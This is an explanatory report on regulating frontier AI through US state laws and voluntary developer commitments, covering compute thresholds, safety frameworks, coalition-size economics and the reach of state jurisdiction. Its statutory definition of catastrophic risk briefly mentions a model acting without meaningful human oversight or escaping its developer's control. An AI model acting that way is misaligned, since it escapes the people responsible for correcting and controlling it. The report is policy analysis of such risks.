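# How many US states or AI developers it takes to regulate frontier AI without the federal government

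## What are frontier AI rules without the federal government, and when do they work?

Frontier AI rules are requirements on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mostly concern catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and leave everyday problems like biased hiring software to other laws. As of December 2026, no US federal statute sets such rules, but state legislatures have written some and developers have voluntarily accepted others. Whether these rules work depends partly on who takes part and partly on what people expect them to do.

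### What counts as a frontier model

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad data set and can then serve many purposes, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, uses "frontier model" in its ordinary sense, to mean the most capable foundation models. A law needs a definition that a company can check for itself. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning.

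The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. New York's original bill also required that a model have more than $100 million in computing costs. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version follows California's definition instead.

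The ordinary and legal meanings of "frontier" will diverge as more models exceed the legal threshold for computing power. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, identified Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above the threshold. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (plausibly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be far from the frontier of 2030. California's legislators allowed for this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definition.

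A large frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Smaller frontier developers must make some basic disclosures and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes), which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

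### Who builds them

Very few companies develop frontier AI, mainly because of the cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The largest developers now plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than some of them can raise themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Not all of this money goes into training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used roughly half of its computing capacity in 2025 to serve customers, and much of the rest probably went to experiments. A single training run above 10^26 operations therefore costs far less than these totals, but staying at the frontier year after year is expensive, and few universities still try. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*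 (2026) counted 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the computing capacity of five of the world's top developers. It measured capacity as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would supply the same computing power.

| Developer | Capacity, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
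|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

All five are US companies or belong to one. Other counts differ slightly, but none exceeds eight companies. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* lists seven frontier models, one from each of these five developers plus one each from Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including Microsoft. It also states that no existing model meets the 10^26 threshold, which seems to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

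US states can generally regulate companies that do business within their borders, unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it. Many of the leading frontier AI developers are based in California. Frontier AI is therefore a local industry for California's legislature, as it is for few other governments.

### Two routes

One route is state legislation. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it applies from January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, although some of its main duties start a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois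 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. More demanding bills have not become law. Newsom vetoed one of them, California's SB 1047, in September 2024, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the heaviest state proposals have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have passed. State adoption so far is therefore mostly evidence about rules that developers found acceptable.

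Developers can also make voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include writing and publishing a safety framework. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had each agreed to let a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate models before release. In September 2026, companies signed further commitments in the White House Accord. A voluntary agreement can cover a company in any state or country, and the parties can revise it without a legislative vote, but it also lets a company do less than its peers or withdraw. California's legislators gave roughly this reason for passing SB 53, saying that the major developers already published frameworks but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

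The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws, and its June 2026 order set up only a voluntary scheme for giving officials early access to new models. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsor is reworking it to displace only weaker state laws. But Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

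### What "effective" means

A person who calls one of these rules effective might mean any of four things:

1. The public and officials learn what developers do.
2. Developers follow stated safety practices, and outsiders can check.
3. Developers withhold a dangerous model.
4. The whole frontier slows.

The aims are ordered by how much each requires of a developer, from publishing a document on its website to giving up its competitive position.

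Disclosure is the aim with the most results so far. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states on the day in May 2026 when the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five developers in the table above published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It is less clear how much of this was due to the state laws, because European Union deadlines were approaching too. The state laws seem to deserve credit for some of the added detail, but probably not for the frameworks' existence, since the big developers had published frameworks before any state required them.

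Publishing a framework doesn't ensure that a company follows it. Illinois has gone furthest in checking. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The audit is a real check, but the act lets each developer write its own framework, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a vague one. The Future of Life Institute found that current frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Outside checks have also been hard to enact. According to CSIS, legislators removed outside audits or evaluations from drafts of both the California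 and New York laws.

Anthropic supplied the best-known case of a withheld model in April 2026, when it restricted the release of Mythos. CSIS describes Mythos as reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, and the company said it was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public, as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) recounts. No state law ordered this. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that duty. What SB 53 does is subtler. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so a company that had promised there to hold back models above some danger threshold would break the law by releasing one. It could, however, rewrite the promise, provided that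 it published the change and a justification within 30 days. For now the decision to withhold rests with the developer. (Mythos also shows that the four aims need not arrive in order. Anthropic held the model back well before any state's audit requirement applied.)

Slowing the whole frontier is different because no developer can do it alone. If the five companies in the table agreed to freeze their computing capacity for a year, they would give up a great deal of growth, though better training methods would still bring some progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If only Anthropic froze its capacity, the fastest of the other four would set the frontier, and those four held about four fifths of the group's capacity at the end of 2025. None of the three state laws limits a developer's computing capacity.

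### Critical mass, and why counting misleads

The critical mass for a rule is the smallest set of participants at which the rule achieves its stated aim. It depends on which states take part as well as how many. A developer that disliked a Wyoming law could stop serving the least populous state in the country with little loss, but leaving California would mean giving up the largest state market and, for many developers, moving the head office.

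The three states with frontier laws are only 6% of the states, but they have about 20% of the population, and WTOP News reports that lawmakers put their share of the US AI market at roughly 40%. That last estimate is rough and comes from people with an interest in its being large. It also doesn't by itself establish the "de facto national standard" that supporters infer from it, which requires a further argument about how companies respond. Still, these states surely have a larger share of the market than their number suggests. Conversely, if ten small states passed identical laws, the number of states with frontier laws would more than quadruple, but perhaps nothing would change, because every developer within their reach might already be complying with California's.

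Counting companies is no more reliable. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, at least twice as many as Brookings thinks SB 53 covers, so many of them must fall outside the state laws' definition of a large frontier developer. The frontier developers also differ in size. An agreement without SpaceXAI would miss about 10% of the five companies' computing capacity, while one without OpenAI would miss 28%. Capacity is itself an imperfect measure of a developer's importance. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cautions that the developers with the most computing power do not necessarily have the best models. And if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, even the smallest of the five could defeat it by releasing one model with that capability, although the other four had held back.

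## Why does the number needed depend on the rule?

Some rules need only one participant, while others fail if a single capable company refuses. The number depends on how participants' efforts combine and on what each gains by staying out. Economists study both in their work on public goods, which are benefits that people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide them. Better information about AI models is a public good, and so is a lower chance of an AI catastrophe. People are tempted to free ride on such goods by leaving others to provide them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI developers probably face this temptation. An accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could make the public distrust the whole industry, so each company benefits from its rivals' caution as well as its own.

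### Three ways contributions add up

Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Jack Hirshleifer, 1983) described two alternatives. Under a best-shot rule the amount equals the largest single contribution, and under a weakest-link rule it equals the smallest. If three parties contribute 1, 2 and 6 units, everyone gets 9 units under the sum rule, 6 under best-shot and 1 under weakest-link.

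In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts international problems in a similar way. One country can build a satellite navigation system that the whole world uses. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up across countries, but the smallest countries hardly affect the total (a review of the book gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples). Eradicating smallpox required success in every country, because the disease could have spread again from any country that still had it.

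The four aims of frontier AI rules fit these patterns, but the same aim can follow one pattern among states and another among developers.

| Aim | Among states | Among developers |
|---|---|---|
| The public learns what developers do | One is enough | Each adds a share |
| Outsiders can check safety practices | One is enough | Each adds a share |
| Developers withhold a dangerous model | One is enough only if its law binds every capable developer | The weakest decides |
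| The whole frontier slows | One is enough only if its law binds every capable developer | The weakest decides |

When a developer posts its safety framework to comply with California's law, people in every state can read it. A second state that requires the same document therefore adds little. But each framework covers only one company's models, so the public learns more with each developer that publishes one. Audits work in much the same way, since people in other states can read the summaries that Illinois will require.

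A limit on pace is different because if four of five leading developers slow down, the fifth still determines how fast the frontier advances, though the others' restraint may slow it somewhat. Adding states doesn't help if none of them can regulate that fifth developer.

These patterns also affect who acts. Hirshleifer's theory implies that free riding should be greatest under a best-shot rule and least under a weakest-link rule, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in experiments. So after California required disclosure, other states had little practical reason to require it too. New York and Illinois legislated anyway, perhaps because legislators wanted credit with their own voters, or because they wanted something California's law lacked, as Illinois did with its audits.

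### The smallest group that gains

Even when a group is large enough to achieve an aim, its members may not want to belong to it. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) studied either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. His first example was professional ice hockey, where most players went without helmets even after a stick had badly injured one of them. One player thought this was foolish but didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't, and expected that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

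Many such situations are prisoner's dilemmas. Each party does better by not restraining itself, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone showed restraint. With two parties, cooperation is worthwhile only if it includes both. With more, a group that cooperates might be better off than if nobody had, even though the rest free ride and do better still. Schelling called the size of the smallest such group *k*. If *k* equals the total number of parties, an agreement is worthwhile only if it includes everyone.

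*k*, the number needed for the members to profit, can differ from the critical mass, the number needed for the rule to achieve its aim. For example, four of six developers might all gain from slowing down together while the other two kept advancing the frontier at their own speed.

Schelling also asked whether *k* depends on the number of outsiders (parties that have not joined), and compared two groups of whalers. One group wants to limit the catch. If enough other ships hunt without limit, the group can't save the whales or benefit from trying, no matter how many whalers join it. The other group wants a lighthouse. It needs only enough members to share the cost, however many free riders use the light.

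Schelling's harbor example shows how much outsiders can affect the number who must agree. Suppose a harbor clogs when more than 40 vessels are operating. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to sail only a third of the time, 30 of their ships will be operating at any time, and the 10 unrestrained ships bring the total to 40. With 120 shipowners, all of them would have to agree, so adding 20 owners raises the number needed by 30.

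Disclosure resembles the lighthouse, because a new developer that publishes nothing doesn't make the existing frameworks less informative. A pace limit resembles the whaling quota. It might even attract outsiders, since investors could find a new rival more appealing once the leaders had slowed down. (Schelling made a similar point about fishing, where the number of boats may depend on how well each can do inside and outside the rationing scheme.)

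The temptation to stay out can also change as a group grows. When more whalers limit their catch, a ship that doesn't can catch more, so the temptation rises. A pace limit would presumably work the same way for AI developers, since each new member would leave more customers for outsiders to win. When more shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, each pays less, so joining gets easier. The same would presumably be true of developers sharing the cost of safety tests.

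### Six developers and no enforcer

No court can force countries to stay in a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asked which agreements hold because every member prefers to stay and every outsider prefers to remain outside. He found that when many countries share a resource, such agreements improve little on having no agreement.

The simplest version of the argument uses the linear payoffs from *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998). Suppose six identical developers each decide whether to restrain themselves, perhaps by postponing their largest training runs. A developer that restrains itself loses 3.5 but provides a benefit of 1 to every developer, including itself. If *z* developers restrain themselves, each of them gets *z* − 3.5, and each of the others gets *z*.

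| Developers restraining themselves | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | – | 15 |

A developer acting alone would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so it won't act. Three developers acting together would still lose 0.5 each, but four would gain 0.5 each, so *k* is 4.

To find out which group would last, Barrett models the decisions in stages. The parties first decide whether to join. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, while each outsider decides alone. Outsiders never restrain themselves, because they would lose more than they gain. Members restrain themselves only if there are at least four of them. Everyone can foresee this when deciding whether to join.

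In a group of five, a member gains by leaving. The other four continue because they still gain by doing so, and the leaver's payoff rises from 1.5 to 4. If a member left a group of four, the remaining three would lose by continuing, so they would stop. The leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0, so no member leaves and the group settles at four.

Four members of a group of five could threaten to abandon restraint if the fifth left, and the fifth would stay if it believed them. But carrying out the threat would cost each of the four 0.5, so they would all prefer to overlook the departure. Barrett requires that a punishment be one that the punishers, acting together, would want to impose. This condition keeps the group small. With costs like these, the stable group is no larger even when every member always keeps its promises, because an honest developer can decline to sign.

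Four members secure two thirds of the possible total gain, but they keep only 2 of the 10 units they create. The other 8 go to the two outsiders. Everyone would therefore rather be an outsider, and the model doesn't determine which four become members.

The size of the stable group depends heavily on the cost of restraint. Keeping the benefit at 1 and changing only the cost gives these results:

| Cost of restraint | Stable group | Total gain from that group | Total gain if all six joined |
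|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

All six join when restraint means giving up 5.5, but they have little to gain. When it means giving up only 1.5, they have much more to gain, yet only two join. Barrett found the same inverse relationship more generally, with self-enforcing agreements attracting full participation when the total gains from cooperating are small. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement changes much. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and one explanation is that most of them were already willing to do nearly everything the commitments required.

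The number four is an illustration, not a forecast for AI. A paper from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization works through a model by Barrett in which ten equal countries choose how much pollution to cut. Members cut more when another country joins and less when one leaves, which *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes as a carrot and a stick, but the incentive is weak. A fourth member would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so only three countries take part. Total benefits rise from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the stable group can range from no countries to all of them.

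### Requiring everyone to join

A minimum participation clause makes an agreement binding only once a stated number or share of parties has joined. Suppose the six developers agree that nobody has to restrain itself unless all six sign. If the other five sign, each developer gets 2.5 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal stops the agreement from starting. The clause removes the most attractive option, which was to stay out and collect 5 while the others restrained themselves.

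But the clause works only if the parties would rather abandon the agreement than continue without the last one. If one developer refuses, the other five can still get 1.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. A developer that expects them to do so will hold out and get 5.

*Consensus Treaties* (Barrett 2002) therefore uses a weaker standard of rationality than usual and finds that countries will often do better with a treaty that depends on every country taking part. Such treaties may be "broad but shallow", because more demanding obligations give each party more reason to leave and so need harsher punishments, which the others may be unwilling to carry out. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) points out that even if every country signs such a treaty, free riding will still show up in how little each one promises.

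State legislatures might find it easier to resist dropping the clause. If a statute took effect only after three other states had passed the same law, a legislature that wanted to go ahead with only two would have to amend it. Developers can't easily commit themselves in this way, but they have an option that countries lack. Barrett notes that firms can sign contracts that courts enforce, where the law permits them to cooperate. Such a contract would bind only the developers that signed it.

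Requiring everyone to join also gives each party a veto. If restraint cost one of the six developers 7 instead of 3.5, that developer would lose 1 even with full participation, so it would refuse and the agreement would collapse. The other five would gain a total of 12.5 from full participation, so they could pay the reluctant developer slightly more than 1 to join, or they could set the minimum at five and proceed without it. Setting the minimum at five works for safety practices, where each participant adds a share of the benefit, but not for a pace limit if the excluded developer can advance the frontier alone.

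### Where real parties differ from the six

Real states and developers aren't equal. Schelling suggested treating a party with twice the influence and twice the stake as two ordinary parties. If one developer counted double, five companies would make up the six units in the example. A stable group would then need three companies if it included the large one, or all four of the others if it didn't.

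A party with a large enough stake may not need partners. If a developer lost 3.5 from restraint and gained 4, it would act alone. The same could be true of a state, which may help explain why California passed a disclosure law without waiting for others. Inequality among the parties can also make an agreement easier to form, since those with the most to gain would naturally join first. But according to the FAO paper, it can also produce several possible stable groups, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

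The example also assumes that everyone can see who is complying. Schelling made the same assumption, and cautioned that it describes a special and often unusually easy case. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, but a large training run inside a company's own data center is much harder to observe. In the stable group of four, a member that secretly broke its promise would get 3 instead of 0.5 until the other three noticed. A pace limit may therefore depend on outside checks, even though checking and slowing are separate aims.

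A third assumption, that each developer's restraint helps a little, matters even more for a pace limit. If restraint instead achieved nothing until all six developers restrained themselves, and then gave each of them 6, a developer whose five rivals had joined would get 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 by joining and 0 by refusing. Each would want to join as long as the others did, so the parties would need neither a minimum participation clause nor a punishment. *The Corona-Pandemic*, which analyzes similar weakest-link problems, finds that a treaty is redundant if the parties are identical and make no mistakes. Smallpox eradication had roughly this structure. Once the other countries had eliminated the disease, a country that was close to eliminating it gained by doing so too.

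Developers might see a race to dangerous AI in the same way, but only if they think nobody can win it. If a developer that keeps going while the other five hold back gets a prize of 3, breaking the agreement yields 3 and complying yields 2.5, so the agreement fails. The outcome therefore depends on how much developers believe a lead is worth, and how likely they think it is that racing would end in catastrophe for the leader too. Uncertainty also makes agreement harder. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett, explains that a catastrophe threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, but that uncertainty about where the threshold lies turns it back. Nobody knows at which AI capability, if any, developers would need to stop.

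### Penalties on outsiders

So far, outsiders have lost only the extra restraint that their joining would have brought about. Members could change this by penalizing outsiders. Suppose each member of the six-party agreement can impose a penalty of 1 on every outsider without losing anything itself. With three members, an outsider gets 3 in benefits and loses 3 in penalties, leaving it with 0. If it joins as the fourth member it gets 0.5, so it joins. The fifth and sixth developers have even stronger reasons to join. With only two members, however, an outsider still does better by staying out. Three members are therefore a tipping point. Once the agreement has three, it grows until it includes everyone.

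William Nordhaus applied this idea to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In a simple model without penalties, he found that only groups of two or three identical countries were stable, however many countries there were. As a remedy, he proposed a club whose members keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Members who dissolve an agreement to punish one defector also hurt themselves, whereas a modest tariff can benefit the countries that impose it, so they have less reason to relent.

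In one of Nordhaus's examples, the United States must decide whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25 per ton. Without a tariff on non-members, joining would leave the country $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off, because it would avoid the tariff and collect it from the remaining non-members.

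Nordhaus then simulated 15 world regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff captured all the potential gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff failed to bring every region in, because many preferred the tariff to such expensive emissions cuts. A more demanding rule therefore needs a larger penalty. These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate with their own tariffs, which seems optimistic when the outsider is as powerful as the United States.

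A small group can sometimes set the terms for everyone else. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) models a club in which an inner group sets a high carbon price and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs. In the model, the stable inner group was just the United States and the European Union, and global emissions cuts were four and a half times as large as without coordination.

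The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is an example of penalties working. It bans trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and outsiders, and nearly every country has joined. Barrett thinks the threat to block trade was credible mainly because members worried about leakage, the movement of a regulated activity to places or firms that the rule doesn't cover. If production was going to move abroad, members had their own reasons to block the imports. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties implicitly threatened to restrict its trade, and this worked. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable penalty for staying out.

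US states can't put tariffs on one another's goods, so they have no obvious way to punish a state that declines to regulate AI. But they can penalize companies, as they did with cigarette makers that stayed out of the 1998 tobacco settlement. For frontier AI this may be all they need, because a developer that must obey California's rules to do business there has a reason to comply even if Wyoming has no rules of its own. Compulsory insurance is another possibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses a scheme in which the insurer would become a central body for the industry's self-regulation, and companies could not opt out as they could with a voluntary club.

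How strong a penalty must be also depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework costs a developer little, so even a modest fine or the loss of one large state's customers should outweigh the savings from refusing. The same penalty might not deter a developer that expected to lead the field by ignoring a limit on the pace of AI development.

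## How does a state's law reach a developer based elsewhere?

Before a state can penalize an out-of-state developer, the state's law must cover the company, its courts must have jurisdiction over it, and its officials must be able to collect the penalty. Even then, the law doesn't require the developer to protect people in other states. Developers that give them the same protection usually do so because complying in only one state would be harder or more expensive.

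### What ties a developer to the state

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions but treat geography differently. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has no clause that limits it to California. Its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location, and deploying a model means making it available to a third party anywhere. The $500 million revenue test also counts revenue from anywhere. California's earlier law on training data does have a geographic limit, since it covers only AI systems available to Californians.

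Courts generally presume that a legislature means to regulate conduct connected with its own state, so a California court probably wouldn't apply SB 53 to a company that had never done anything there. A head office in California is clearly enough of a connection, and offering a model to Californians probably is too. Mondaq interprets the text of all three laws more broadly, as covering any developer whose models users in the state can access. That is a plausible prediction of what courts will decide about California's law, but SB 53 contains no such wording.

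New York's legislators were more explicit. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, limits the act to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Engineers in Manhattan who helped train the model, a data center in Buffalo or subscribers in Queens would presumably be enough. The Illinois General Assembly attached similar wording to just one duty. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The Illinois law's sections on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports have no geographic limit. New York also requires a filing, and both states' forms must identify the company's main owners and its offices in the state, which should help officials identify whom to sue.

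These differences matter most for models that developers haven't released. Suppose a company in Texas trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research, without any staff or computers in New York. New York's act wouldn't cover that model, even if the company sold older ones to millions of New Yorkers. California's and Illinois's laws contain no such exclusion, and both require large developers to send officials regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a court might be reluctant to let either state regulate research that takes place entirely in Texas.

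For released models, use by a state's residents is a stronger basis for jurisdiction than incorporation in the state. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) points out that a law covering every company that does business in the state is harder to avoid than one covering only companies incorporated there. A company can reincorporate elsewhere with some paperwork, but it would lose money by giving up the state's customers. The EU's AI Act likewise applies to any organization that places AI systems on the EU market or affects people in the EU, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026).

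### Getting the company into court, and collecting

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, a company can be sued over almost anything in a state where it is "at home", usually the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its head office. In any other state, the company must have deliberately done business there, and the suit must arise from or relate to that business. California courts therefore have jurisdiction if the state's attorney general sues OpenAI, because its head office is in San Francisco. To sue OpenAI in Illinois, that state's attorney general would have to base jurisdiction on the company's business there.

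A state's courts should be able to hear a suit against an out-of-state developer that has paying customers in the state. In *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), Ford argued that Montana's courts couldn't hear a suit about a crash in Montana because it had designed, built and first sold the car elsewhere. The Supreme Court disagreed because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana. Illinois courts could probably hear a suit against a developer that trained its model in Texas and sold subscriptions in Illinois, for the same reason. The developer could argue that a missing safety framework, unlike a crash, doesn't injure anyone in Illinois in particular. That argument seems weak if the suit is about a model the company sells there, but stronger if the model is unreleased. Jurisdiction is also less certain if the company's only link to the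 state is a website that residents can visit, because courts look for signs that the company sought business there.

A state could remove much of this doubt by requiring companies to agree to be sued in its courts when they register to do business there. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law of this kind, although it left some constitutional objections open.

Winning in court is useful only if the state can collect. The big US developers have customers in all three states, and often offices, so they have assets a state can seize. A foreign company may have none. DeepSeek in China, for example, publishes its models' weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, so a New Yorker can run such a model without paying DeepSeek. If New York's attorney general sued a company like this that met the act's thresholds, and the company ignored the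 suit, the court could rule against it in its absence. But New York would then have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the ruling, and courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's penalties. Officials could try to seize money that American customers owed the company, but customers may owe very little to a company that gives its models away. The duties in all three laws also fall on developers, so they don't by themselves stop an American cloud company from hosting the foreign model. A state's power over a foreign developer therefore depends mostly on how much the developer wants American business.

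### When one version is cheaper than two

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the spread of strict standards from a large, rich market. He took the name from the state's vehicle emissions rules, and contrasted it with a "Delaware effect", in which states loosen their rules to attract companies. The law professor Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect", in which European Union rules spread in the same way. Her account has five conditions:

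1. The jurisdiction has a large market.
2. It has the regulatory capacity to write and enforce good rules.
3. Its standards are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away.
5. Compliance is indivisible, meaning that one standard is cheaper to meet than several.

US states meet these conditions unevenly. California's market is plainly large enough. A rule tied to users is also harder to escape than one tied to data centers, because a developer can move a training run from California to Texas but can't move its Californian customers.

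It is less clear whether the states' rules are stricter than the EU's. According to Mondaq, the EU's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure, so the EU regulates more models. A developer that already complies with EU rules may have little to change for California.

Regulatory capacity may be the states' weakest point, and a developer that expects no enforcement has little reason to change anything, in that state or elsewhere. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. In Illinois, they will report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Neither emergency agency specializes in AI. New York's act provides for a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by large frontier developers. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, which opposes these state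 laws, cites the delays in implementing Colorado's AI act as a sign that states pass laws they aren't able to administer.

A state's rule reaches beyond its borders through indivisibility, which means that a company finds it impractical or uneconomical to make separate versions of its product for different markets. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) explains when to expect this. A company facing a strict new rule first decides whether to stay in the market. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or maintain two versions. It pays the fixed cost of compliance in both cases, so that cost doesn't affect the second decision.

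Suppose California requires a safeguard that makes a chatbot refuse more requests, and no other state does. Outside California, the developer would earn $1,000 million without the safeguard and $990 million with it, because some customers dislike the refusals. Running the safeguard outside California would cost another $5 million. Let *D* be the cost of building and maintaining a second version.

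| Outside California ($ million) | One version everywhere | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 990 | 1,000 |
| Cost of running the safeguard | 5 | 0 |
| Cost of a second version | 0 | *D* |
| Left over | 985 | 1,000 − *D* |

The developer will use one version everywhere if *D* is more than $15 million. If it can switch the safeguard off for users outside California, *D* might be $1 million, and it will keep two versions. If it would have to train a second model for $200 million, it will apply the safeguard for all users.

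The more business a developer has outside California, the more reason it has to build a second version. If that business doubled, the lost revenue and running costs of extending the safeguard there would double too, and the developer would pay up to $30 million for a second version. A small state's rule is therefore less likely to spread than a large state's, even if the developer never considers leaving. But some customers may take compliance as a sign of quality. If the safeguard raised revenue elsewhere by more than it cost to run, the developer would extend it however cheap a second version was.

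Siegmann and Anderljung add the cost of locating each customer, but they expect it to be low because checking an internet address would probably be enough. They think the main question is how early in production the two versions must diverge, which they call early or late forking. Changing the training data is an early fork and may require a new model. Late forks can be very cheap. For example, when European driver-assistance rules changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to restrict Autopilot there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

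Even a rule that a company can cheaply extend to other markets at first may cost more as the company gains users. For example, a company that moderates content to one country's standard worldwide needs more moderators for each additional market. Facebook reportedly had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators in 2021. The cost of human oversight of AI systems could grow in the same way.

### Which duties can a developer confine to one state?

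The result of this comparison depends on the duty. Some of the duties below are already in state law, and a state might later require others, such as limits on release dates.

| Duty | Can a developer confine it to one state? |
|---|---|
| Restrict training data or the main training run | Only by training a second model |
| Protect model weights from theft | No |
| Publish and follow a company-wide safety framework | Hardly |
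| Undergo an audit of that framework | Hardly |
| Report safety incidents | The report, but not the monitoring behind it |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, by workplace |
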